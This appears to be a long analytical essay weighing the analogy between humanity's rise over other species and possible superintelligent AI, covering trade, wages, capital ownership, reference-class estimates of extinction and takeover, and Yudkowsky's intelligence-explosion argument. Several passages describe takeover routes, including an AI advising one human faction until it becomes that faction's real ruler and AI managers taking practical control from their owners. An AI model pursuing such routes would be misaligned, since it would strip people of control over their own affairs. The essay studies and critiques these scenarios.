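Vinding argues that people could understand a great deal about a superintelligent machine in advance, because they already have general theories of physics, computation, economics and strategic behaviour, and any machine would have to operate within the same physical limits. People who use the analogy often assume instead that humans would be as baffled by such a machine as chimpanzees are by the purpose of a parliament or a power station.

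He draws on two other writers. Robin Hanson responds to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, and that a mind that can think abstractly and draw on sciences of the mind can grasp the general nature of more capable minds. The technologist Ramez Naam considers an extreme case, a computer built from all the matter of a solar system. Physics limits how much it could compute over its star's lifetime and how quickly it could exchange messages with a similar computer at another star. Game theory suggests that the programs inside it would compete for its finite resources.

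This asymmetry helps people prepare. Chimpanzees cannot predict what a logging company will do and plan for it, but humans can predict that an AI with almost any goal might try to get more computing power, and they can design safeguards with that in mind.

But a general understanding of an opponent is not enough to beat it, as Vinding's own chess figures show. He uses them to argue that the human range of ability is wide. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the best rating any human has reached is 2,882, and one estimate for the best possible machine is around 3,600, so the gap above the best human is less than a third of the gap below. Yet by the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points lower can expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. The world champion knows the rules perfectly and can understand in detail why the machine's moves are good, but usually only after losing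 the game.

The machine might also understand humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one group of pessimistic chains, a far more intelligent entity could model, predict and exploit humans, who would then be unable to control it or negotiate with it. Vinding's argument does not answer this, since it concerns only how well humans could understand the machine. Real conflicts also differ from chess in ways that could help the less intelligent side, which may start with far more resources or be able to refuse to take part. Vinding says that his essay is not a case for complacency.

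### Trade with a stronger party

Humans and AI systems might also share a language in which to make deals, which humans and apes never did. People who doubt that this would help often say that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who led the writing of AI Impacts' page on the second species argument, thinks they misunderstand the reason, which is that humans cannot communicate with ants.

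She thinks ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, looking for leaks inside walls, or simply leaving people's kitchens. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around three dollars in sugar, and allows five dollars to make the job attractive. She also estimates that meat ants strip 70 grams a day from a small carcass. That is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could clean the floor more cheaply than a human cleaner. These numbers are rough, but her argument doesn't depend on their precision. People can kill ants or take their food, but they can't force ants to do most of this work. They don't buy it either, because they can't tell ants what they want or what they will pay.

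Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way in return for payment. Grace concedes, however, that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans can, whereas ants can reach places that people cannot. Humans could then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans.

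The economic principle of comparative advantage is a reason to think that trade could continue even then. It holds that two parties gain when each specialises in the work that requires it to give up the least other work, even if one party is better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay in his economics newsletter Noahpinion, Noah Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing power that can do either an hour of medicine or an hour of engineering. The table gives his figures, with an added assumption that the human doctor would be a poor engineer.

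| Worker | Value of an hour of medicine | Value of an hour of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
| Human | 200 dollars | 50 dollars |

If the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, together they produce $1,050 of value. If they swap, they produce $2,200. The human therefore keeps the medical job, even though the AI is five times better at it, because the AI's time is worth more in engineering.

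But the doctor in this example may not be able to live on her pay. Nobody will pay her more than the appointment is worth, so she earns at most 1,600 dollars in an eight-hour day. Suppose the owners of AI systems want land and energy for data centres, and bid up prices until a day's food and housing cost 2,000 dollars. The doctor still gains from trade, since she would earn only 400 dollars a day as an engineer, but she cannot afford food and housing. She cannot grow her own food instead unless she already owns land. As a comment under *AGI will not make labor worthless* puts it, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid.

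The standard warning is the case of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived. But their land and care cost more than their work was worth, and their numbers fell sharply. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep some horses for entertainment, so new uses can exist without being enough for everyone.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) expresses the argument mathematically. It starts with a standard model in which output is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is less than one, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology also increases, and an AI that can do any job counts as an extra worker.

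If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, multiplying the labour supply by 100 lowers the wage by about 84% when capital and technology stay the same. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage does not change. If land matters too and its supply is fixed, so that b is only 0.3, the wage falls by about 37% even when capital grows as much as labour. Better technology could offset this fall, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years, but he expects innovation to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits.

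In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor, since wages could then stay as low as the cost of running an AI, which might be far less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century.

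Smith argues that people could keep good jobs, but only if something limits AI without also limiting people. If chips are the bottleneck, humans can keep well-paid work, and in a much richer society patients might pay 2,000 dollars for an appointment. If the bottleneck is energy or land, AI competes with humans for what they need to live. He therefore suggests legal limits on how much of those resources data centres can use, and expects most governments to step in before people starve.

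Humans and AI might also share a legal system. Humans would write the first laws that applied to AI, whereas apes have no part in making human law. AI systems that traded with one another would need secure property and reliable contracts, so they might hesitate to weaken those rules by robbing humans. But laws protect a weaker party only while somebody powerful enough is willing to enforce them. If AI systems could enforce contracts among themselves without protecting human property, humans would need some other source of bargaining power.

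### Whether owning capital would protect people

Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett points out that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Smith's essay assumes that humans own the AI systems and receive the profits, in which case humanity could live comfortably as investors.

The blogger Beren doubts that this would last, even if the transition were peaceful and humans owned everything at the start. He compares humanity with the European landowning aristocracy before the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost most of their relative power within one or two centuries, often without violence. They had seemed ideally placed to profit from industry, because it needed enormous investment and they held most of the capital and controlled politics.

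Beren gives several reasons why landowners had trouble capturing the wealth that industry created. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, which landowners did not understand as well. Much of the growth came from new firms that reinvested their own profits, so outsiders could not buy a share of everything. Landowners could take most of what a tenant farmer produced because they knew what a field would yield, but they did not know what a factory would. Even when investors owned a business, its managers knew more about it and made most of the decisions. Beren expects this problem to be worse with AI managers, who might run companies that their human owners could not follow. Practical control could then pass to the AIs while humans still owned the shares.

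Beren also argues that small losses compound. If the original owners capture 99% of the new value in each round of growth and newcomers get 1%, the owners' share shrinks by 1% each time and falls to half after 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents have historically captured less than half of new value. If they captured exactly half, their share would fall to about 3% after five rounds.

The calculation assumes that AI owners never lose any of their share to humans. If they also lost 1% of it in each round, the two sides would settle at half each. If they lost 0.1%, humans would settle at about 9%. The human share therefore depends on the ratio of the two loss rates, and taxes or ownership rules could change both. The comparison with aristocrats has another weakness, because the industrialists who displaced them could legally own factories, whereas AI systems cannot currently own property in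 their own right. Governments could keep it that way, although this would not solve the problem of owners who have lost control of their own companies.

Beren thinks humans would probably live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrank towards zero, and that their political power would outlast their economic power. Humans would still lose control in the sense that matters to the power claim, because they would depend on decisions they no longer made. To avoid this, he proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little direct economic reason to build such systems when obedient ones would be just as useful, a view close to what Boudry and Friederich expect of domesticated AI.

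### The Darwinian honeymoon

*The Darwinian Honeymoon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the enormous improvement in human life over the past few centuries is weaker evidence of future improvement than many people assume. Competition favours whatever is best at spreading and gaining power. At first, the easiest way to grow is often to use an existing kind of agent and give it what it wants. That agent prospers until competition produces something that grows more effectively without it.

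The post's example is the chicken. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, may have numbered in the tens of millions. After people domesticated it they gave it food and shelter, and by 1700 there were perhaps a billion chickens, most of them ranging freely by day. Farmers at that time could not crowd chickens together without spreading disease, so they had to let them live in a fairly natural way. Then antibiotics and vaccines made crowding possible, and added vitamin D replaced sunlight. Today hatcheries kill male chicks of egg-laying breeds on their first day, and farmers raise meat chickens that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks. A chicken in 1700 that judged the future by the past would have been badly wrong. (The post takes its facts from an AI model, with a second copy of the model as fact-checker, so its population figures deserve caution.)

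Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose, for illustration, that a long record of progress is 90% likely if humans will remain secure and 80% likely if a new competitor is about to displace them. The second figure is high because a society has to become rich and technically advanced before it can build such a competitor. Someone who began with even odds should then think security only about 53% likely. Whenever the two probabilities are close, the record of progress will barely change the odds.

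A reader of *The Darwinian Honeymoon* objects that a larger population does not show that chickens were doing well, and asks how desperate people would have to be to accept the same bargain. This weakens the chicken example, but the argument about probability could hold without it. The post acknowledges the more serious objection that humans are far more powerful and competent than chickens ever were. It also grants that humanity's record of gaining power is a better guide to the future than its record of rising welfare, because people would use power to hold off a competitor.

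The post goes further and calls displacement the default outcome unless something unprecedented prevents it. That does not follow from the argument about evidence. If past progress is weak evidence that humans are safe, it is also weak evidence that they are in danger, so the case for danger needs other evidence. Chickens never controlled the people who kept them, even when the chickens lived well. Their history is a better guide to how humans might fare after losing control than to whether they would lose it, if the machines in charge later found more efficient ways to get what humans had been providing.

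## How much one species can tell us as a statistical precedent

The arguments so far concern the causes of the human rise, but a forecaster can also treat it as data. The frequency with which species that far surpass others in intelligence wipe them out, or take most of what they live on, would give a starting estimate of how likely superhuman AI is to do the same to people, whatever the mechanism. But estimating that frequency requires several cases, and humans are the only clear one.

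Forecasters call this method reference-class forecasting, or taking the outside view. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a team designing an academic curriculum, which can estimate how long the job will take from its own plan (the inside view) or from how long similar jobs took earlier teams (the outside view). For familiar tasks, the outside view is often more accurate. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

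### Freitas-Groff's estimate

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to do the same for superhuman AI. He gave the most weight to the class he calls the emergence of a "relatively superintelligent" species. People already make this comparison informally. Most arguments about dangerous AI also concern intelligence in general, so those arguments should apply to animals too. For example, if intelligent agents tend to seek resources whatever their goals, newly intelligent species should have done so.

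His figures for extinction are mostly shares of species lost. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, along with 67% of the genera and 34% of large and medium-sized mammal species. He also gives a projection, based on present conservation status, that 15.9% of all mammal species will disappear within a century. The prehistoric figures include every loss as if humans caused it, although researchers still dispute how many of the losses were due to climate.

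His measures of resources include the share of land that people use (50%), the share of the Earth's whole surface they use (15%), and humans' and livestock's share of animal biomass (4%) and of all biomass (0.016%). Extrapolating the growth in land use gives 100%. So the choice of measure alone can make human dominance look almost complete or almost negligible.

Freitas-Groff then combines these figures with lower ones for other species. The table gives the weighted means from his summary.

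| Estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction within 10 years | 1.64% | 0.10% | 16 |
| Extinction within 50 years | 6.69% | 0.52% | 13 |
| Extinction over the newcomer's lifetime | 8.91% | 1.19% | 7 |
| Share of resources within 10 years | 1.54% | 0.0013% | 1,200 |
| Share of resources within 50 years | 5.99% | 0.014% | 425 |
| Share of resources eventually | 12.0% | 0.028% | 425 |

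The two means differ so much because very small inputs pull down a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic one. For example, two of Freitas-Groff's inputs, 50% and 0.11%, have an arithmetic mean of about 25%. He instead takes the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1 to 1 and about 1 to 900. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

A geometric mean makes sense when the inputs are noisy estimates of one quantity. Freitas-Groff's inputs are closer to competing answers about which cases resemble AI. Someone who thinks 50% and 0.11% are equally likely to be the right answer should bet as if the chance were 25%, so the arithmetic mean suits these inputs better. The arithmetic mean also depends heavily on how much weight the largest inputs get, and Freitas-Groff set the weights by judgement.

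Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. For lifetime extinction, its summary table gives a mean of 8.91% and a geometric mean of 1.19%, but its detailed section gives 11.0% and 1.94%. For another of Freitas-Groff's classes, the share of the economy that AI might run within fifty years, the mean is given as 30.5%, which can't be right because the lowest estimate in the stated range is 34.3%. Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and asks readers not to treat the priors as definitive.

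Across all its reference classes, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* gives priors for AI causing human extinction by 2070 that run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%. Its priors for AI's share of the resources that humans now control run from 5% to 60%. The paper calls this "takeover", but the measure is broader than AI takeover in the usual sense. In a comment on the forum version, the author explains that AI systems could manage a large share of resources while humans still decided how to use them. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future.

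### The denominator problem

Freitas-Groff knows of no species besides humans that has caused widespread extinction, so he reasons that an average over intelligent species should include many zeros. He divides the human figures by the number of species he counts as intelligent, using either the eight living species of great ape, including humans, or the about 450 species of primate. He chose these groups partly because their members have large frontal lobes and often use tools, and he thinks these counts roughly match the number of animals with relatively large brains.

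The table shows how this affects the 50% loss of megafauna. The last column is a separate illustration, not taken from the study, of how likely the next such species is to become dominant.

| Members of the class | Number of species | Megafauna loss per species | Chance that the next one dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Living great apes | 8 | 6.25% | 17% |
| Living primates | 450 | 0.11% | 0.3% |

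The last column uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about a frequency. It adds half a success and half a failure to the observed counts, so after s successes in n cases, the estimated chance of success next time is (s + 0.5) / (n + 1). One dominant species in one case gives 1.5 / 2, or 75%. One in eight gives 1.5 / 9, or about 17%, and one in 450 gives 1.5 / 451, or about 0.3%.

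The 75% estimate has a 95% interval from about 15% to almost 100%, so a single success rules out very little. With 450 cases the interval is far narrower, but only because lemurs and marmosets are counted as cases of the same kind as humans.

The right row depends on what made humans dominant. If the cause was being cleverer than most other animals, chimpanzees belong in the class, and their failure to become dominant counts against the power claim, much as in Carlsmith's remark about chimpanzees and mice. If the cause was language and the ability to accumulate technology, humans are the only living ape in the class. AI systems already use language and write software, so someone who holds this second view has some reason to compare them with humans and leave out gorillas. However, choosing the defining traits after seeing which species became dominant almost guarantees a success rate of 100%.

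Freitas-Groff also counts only living species, to avoid including very short-lived ones, and so leaves out the extinct hominins. Adding the 15 or so species of the Oldowan to the eight great apes would cut the megafauna loss per species from 6.25% to about 2.2%. These hominins may be better comparisons than orangutans, since they had more of the traits that people usually credit for human success and still did not come to dominate.

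Even a perfect count of the species that died out would not give the chance that humans would. A species drawn at random from the megafauna had a 50% chance of extinction, but humans number more than eight billion, live on every continent, and can recognise a threat and organise against it. These differences suggest a lower risk, although an opponent that understood human defences could also attack in ways that Stone Age hunters could not.

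### Two clocks

Most of the human effect on other species came more than 200,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. To estimate what AI would do in ten or fifty years, Freitas-Groff has to convert the human timescale into one for AI, which he does using two measures of time.

The biological clock assumes that AI causes extinctions no faster than a new species would. Humans had no measurable effect in their first fifty years, so under this assumption he multiplies all the human-based figures by zero.

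On the computational clock, the damage depends on how many computations the intelligent agents have performed. Freitas-Groff takes an estimate of the computing done by a human brain from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which forecasts AI progress by comparing computers with brains. He combines it with population figures to estimate how much computing humans did up to the megafauna extinctions and, for modern extinctions, between 1500 and 2022. Using Cotra's forecasts, he estimates a 24.7% chance that AI will match the first amount within ten years and about a 22% chance that it will match the second. He puts both chances at 100% within fifty years.

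The loss of 67% of megafauna genera adds nothing to the forecast at ten or fifty years on the biological clock, but on the computational clock it adds 16.5% at ten years (67% multiplied by 24.7%) and the full 67% at fifty. For resources, he gives the two clocks equal weight, so the fifty-year mean is half the eventual mean.

The pace claim is therefore an assumption in this calculation. Using the same fossils, someone who trusts only the biological clock would place none of the risk implied by the human case in the next half-century, while someone who trusts only the computational clock would place all of it there.

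Neither clock is very convincing alone. Nobody has shown that extinctions follow from the number of computations a species performs, and most of what brains compute goes into seeing and moving. Hunters also had to walk to new continents and raise children there, which faster thinking would have done little to speed up. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that AI might need calendar time to persuade or kill large numbers of people. But a human takes nearly two decades to grow up, while a program can be copied in minutes, so human generations are probably too slow a clock for AI.

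### Rival classes

Freitas-Groff builds several other classes. The table gives his arithmetic means for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources, or chance of transforming the world |
|---|---|---|
| New, relatively intelligent species | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Major inventions | 3.94% | 13.7% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and pandemics | 0.005% | Not estimated |
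| States and firms | Not estimated | 20% |

He includes invasive mammals in the species class because they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem, as AI might, though they are not more intelligent in general. In the data he uses on island birds, from Blackburn and colleagues (2004), each introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while herbivores had no such effect. This class has many cases, and their outcomes are much better documented than those of the Ice Age. But it provides little evidence about intelligence, because a rat endangers ground-nesting birds by eating their eggs rather than by planning.

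A reader of the forum version suggested using the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* arrived as the reference class. Unlike mammoths, they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and territory, as people might compete with AI. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo* had gone extinct because of *Homo sapiens*, which would be about 6%, but he thought the evidence was too unclear to include.

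His count of 18 is too high, because many of those species died out long before *Homo sapiens* existed and so could not have been its victims. Only a few, including the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, were still alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia. All of them are now extinct, but the cause is as uncertain for the others as it is for the Neanderthals, so the share that *Homo sapiens* wiped out could be close to zero or close to 100%.

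Inventions are the most natural class for something that people build. To estimate the chance of extinction, Freitas-Groff counted past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None has, and with no extinctions in n cases the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives 1 / (2n + 2). Nine distinct categories of threatening invention therefore give 5%. Counting individual inventions instead gives about 0.6%. Both numbers come largely from the prior, because nobody can observe a human extinction and add it to the count. (This is a different base rate from the one for sudden jumps in technology, which concerns how fast an invention improves and not what it does to people.)

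Freitas-Groff treats states and firms as a kind of superhuman intelligence, since each combines many minds. In his data, US government spending equals about 44% of the country's economic output, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. But people run these organisations and own or vote in many of them. Governments also spend money on pensions and roads for people, so that money is not lost to humans in the way that a forest is lost to gorillas.

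### European conquests as a class

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo looks at takeovers in which both sides were human. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with around 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, although completing the conquest took the Spanish about forty years. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

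Kokotajlo thinks the invaders succeeded partly because they had better technology, but also because they had more experience of conquest and were better at strategy and diplomacy. They divided their opponents and fought mostly through local allies. By analogy, an AI might take over without overwhelming technology, perhaps by advising one group of humans in a conflict with another and gradually becoming that group's real ruler.

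He expects the objection that he picked his cases for their outcomes, and replies that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He had also never heard of Afonso when he began the essay, and found him after predicting from the first two cases that a third would exist. That is some evidence of a real pattern, but it doesn't give a success rate, because he was searching for a success.

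Counting failures makes the record less impressive. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of those who marched inland survived. A fair count would include every small expedition that set out to conquer a large society, but Kokotajlo does not attempt one.

Readers also argued that disease mostly explains the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés's campaign had begun, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. But Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war, so the American cases are better evidence of what a small force can do to a society already in disorder than to a stable one.

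These conquests, like other conflicts between human societies, provide no evidence about differences in native intelligence. But they are evidence against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. They are also relevant to the claim about pace, because the Aztec empire fell within about two years of meeting an opponent it had never faced.

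### Reference-class tennis

With so many classes available, a dispute can turn into reference class tennis. Yudkowsky's essay gives three examples of how people classify self-improving AI. One LessWrong user grouped the expectation of it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which in his view had always been wrong. Robin Hanson placed it among rare accelerations in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which he sees as the two largest changes in how complex things come to exist. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it resembled one class and not the others.

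Yudkowsky's own rule for using the outside view, which means predicting from how similar past cases turned out, is much stricter. The method works for predicting when students will finish their essays because a new essay differs from past essays no more than they differ from one another, and the same habits cause all the delays. There, he thinks a forecaster can reasonably stop looking for further arguments. Farming and self-improving AI are not similar in this way, so he would stop predicting from reference classes and reason about causes, even if this gives only weak and vague predictions.

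Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed about this several years earlier, in a 2005 mailing list exchange. Yudkowsky claimed that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, denied this. He proposed that forecasters facing an event with no apparent reference class could use past predictions of supposedly unprecedented things, and count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied in the same exchange that if a reference class is not obvious, a forecaster cannot make one up and call the result an outside view.

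Hanson's class would at least include failures, which most lists of precedents leave out. Its weakness is that a prediction's claim to novelty is better evidence about the people who make predictions than about AI. Responding to Yudkowsky's later essay, Hanson said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and should be judged by how well grounded their concepts are. He also denied ever trying to end the discussion, pointing out that he had answered Yudkowsky's causal arguments at length.

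Freitas-Groff accepts part of the criticism. He thinks reference classes should start a discussion and not end it, and that some are clearly more plausible than others. He argues that comparing the classes shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, worry about AI rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals.

That is a reasonable use of the exercise, but the final estimate still depends heavily on the starting one. Suppose one forecaster starts from his lower mean of 0.03% and another from his upper mean of 4%, and both then accept evidence that is 20 times more likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. The first ends at about 0.6% and the second at about 45%. Even though they agree about all the later evidence, their estimates differ by a factor of 75 because of choices such as how many apes to count. *Inside Outside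 View*, a page on LessWrong, describes the usual result of such disputes as each side "taking my reference class and going home".

Yudkowsky's standard is right for the human case, because with only one past case there is no way to check whether a new case differs from past ones more than they differ from each other. As a general rule it would be too strict, since it would rule out forecasts about almost anything new. Invasive mammals and threatening inventions provide enough cases to constrain a guess, though each group resembles AI in only one respect.

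### Observation selection

Another problem is an observation selection effect, which occurs when people could only have observed certain outcomes, so seeing one of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who asks how often intelligent species arise must belong to one, whether such species are common or appear on one planet in a trillion.

*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because evolution produced it. Even if evolution succeeded only through enormous luck, the intelligent beings that resulted would still find that they had evolved, so their existence may not show that the process was easy. How much it shows depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist,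 human evolution does support the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest looking at abilities that evolved separately in other lineages, such as problem-solving in crows and octopuses. Humans could have evolved whether or not crows were clever, so observation selection affects these cases less. It still has some effect, because if another animal had built a civilisation ten million years ago, humans might never have evolved.

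This selection effect weakens the Beta illustration more than the figures for extinct animals. Humans are the one case in the sample because they became dominant, and they also did the counting, so 75% is far too confident as an estimate of how often intelligence leads to dominance. But people could have evolved, spread across the world and asked these questions without half of the megafauna disappearing. That loss is therefore some evidence of what a dominant species does to others, though not of how likely one was to appear.

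Selection also affects the record of survival. Freitas-Groff notes that observers tend to find themselves in worlds where long-running natural dangers were low, and that this matters less for recent dangers such as engineered pathogens. The problem is worse for his count of threatening inventions, because no one would be left to record a failure. If each of nine categories of invention had carried a 40% chance of extinction, about 1% of civilisations would have survived them all, and every survivor would find the same record of no extinctions that humans have.

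## The argument that a small change in minds produced a large jump

Yudkowsky distrusts reference classes, so he bases his case for the jump claim on causes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks what happens when a mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. The possible answers depend on a number, k, which is roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He models it on the neutron ratio in nuclear fission. If k is well below one, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the economy, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If it is far above one, the first machine that can keep improving itself soon far surpasses humans.

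Nobody can measure k for machines that do not exist yet, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, yet it kept making hominins more intelligent. He argues that if a fairly steady pressure produced fairly steady gains, a mind that applied that pressure to itself should improve faster and faster.

Suppose intelligence I is proportional to the total effort P spent on improving it, so that I = rP. Under natural selection, the effort comes from outside at a steady rate, and intelligence rises in a straight line. If a mind improves itself, the effort it supplies each year is proportional to its own intelligence, so dI/dt = rI, which is exponential growth. The speed of that growth depends on r. Intelligence doubles about every year if r is 0.7 a year, but only about every century if r is 0.007. We can't get a value of r for machines from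 the fossil record, so at best the record supports the shape of the curve.

### Why a costly organ kept growing

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A body could spend that energy on its immune system or muscles instead, so selection favours a larger brain only while the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost:

(dF/dI) × (dI/db) > dC/db

Here b is brain size, I is intelligence, F is the benefit to reproduction and C is the harm to reproduction, including from energy use and difficult births. The left side multiplies the reproductive benefit of a little more intelligence by the intelligence gained from a little more brain. Growth stops when the two sides are equal.

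Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If hominins were already clever enough to outwit a deer and gained nothing from being cleverer, selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Economists call the opposite result the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

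A simple model shows how much this rules out. Suppose each unit of brain does e units of cognitive work and has a cost of c. A brain of size b then does e × b units of work. The table gives the best brain size under three assumptions about how the benefits depend on the work done.

| Benefit of cognitive work | Best brain size | If efficiency doubles | If the cost per unit halves |
|---|---|---|---|
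| Rises with its square root | e/(4c²) | Brain doubles | Brain quadruples |
| Rises with its logarithm | 1/c | No change | Brain doubles |
| Stops rising at a fixed amount w | w/e | Brain halves | No change |

With logarithmic returns, each equal gain requires multiplying the work by the same factor. People who expect self-improvement to fizzle out often assume such returns. If better wiring caused the growth in hominin brains, the model rules out logarithmic returns over that range, though it still allows returns that diminish more slowly, such as square-root returns.

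The model also shows a gap in the argument, because brains can grow when energy becomes easier to obtain, even if their wiring does not improve. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that still constrains the other great apes. Cooking is one possible explanation, since it makes food easier to digest. If easier access to energy explains most of the growth, logarithmic returns are still possible.

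Even if wiring was the cause, the condition concerns only the product of two returns, the intelligence gained from a change in the brain and the reproductive success gained from that intelligence. A small gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in reproduction, for example if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate. Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of advantage would not carry over to a machine working on a scientific problem, where being slightly better brings no outsized reward. In a summary of the paper, Yudkowsky warns against treating brain growth as direct evidence of how much intelligence a larger brain provides.

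He concludes more modestly that getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not require a brain a hundred times larger, since it took one only three or four times larger. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3 and so accounts for about 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition may affect both brain size and IQ. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without needing a brain twice as large.

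The record also suggests that the returns to larger brains eventually levelled off, at least for reproduction. Neanderthal brains were as large as ours or larger, and many people with larger heads than average were born without endangering their mothers. Yudkowsky infers that selection has not pushed strongly for larger brains in recent evolutionary history. This could be because larger brains no longer added much intelligence, or because being more intelligent no longer led to having many more children.

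### Whether improvements became harder to find

Selection for intelligence may have intensified as hominins came to compete more through cleverness. If so, brains may have grown steadily despite falling returns, with each gain requiring more selection than the last.

Yudkowsky answers with two standard results from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to 87,500 generations, or about 2.2 million years. If the advantages of new mutations had become that small, hominin evolution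 would have nearly stopped.

This is a good argument that returns did not collapse, but it again measures advantages in offspring. Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have been catching up with the leader. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none has displaced all the others. However, *Homo sapiens* had close competitors, including the Neanderthals, until about 40,000 years ago, and they died out for reasons that may have had little to do with intelligence. The gap between humans and every other living species is therefore partly due to the extinction of those competitors.

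Yudkowsky applies the evolutionary record to AI by comparing the difficulty of different stages. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He says he would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build a machine equivalent to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so he thinks an engineer who could build the *Homo erectus* machine would already have done most of the work for the human-level one.

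He allows that he could be wrong if engineers match what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like its mind, as chess programs beat people without playing the way people do. Current AI fits this exception fairly well. Language models, which learn to predict text from large amounts of writing, could write essays and computer code while they still lacked some abilities that chimpanzees have. If engineers take a different route from evolution, the order in which evolution solved its problems is a poor guide to the order in which engineers will solve them.

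### Few genetic changes, many new abilities

Yudkowsky later based the claim of a large jump on genes as well as brain size. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he starts from the number of things people can do that none of their ancestors did. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection never selected for skill in these. It favoured hominins who could chip hand-axes, carry water and outwit one another, and the same brains could later build reactors.

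Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so it cannot have added a separate set for each new field of human ability. Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must have given access to many fields at once. He suggests, as an illustration, that chimpanzees already have perception, concepts and a memory for events and skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection might produce a human. If such an addition exists for brains, AI developers might likewise make one modest change to a system and find that it had become much better at nearly everything.

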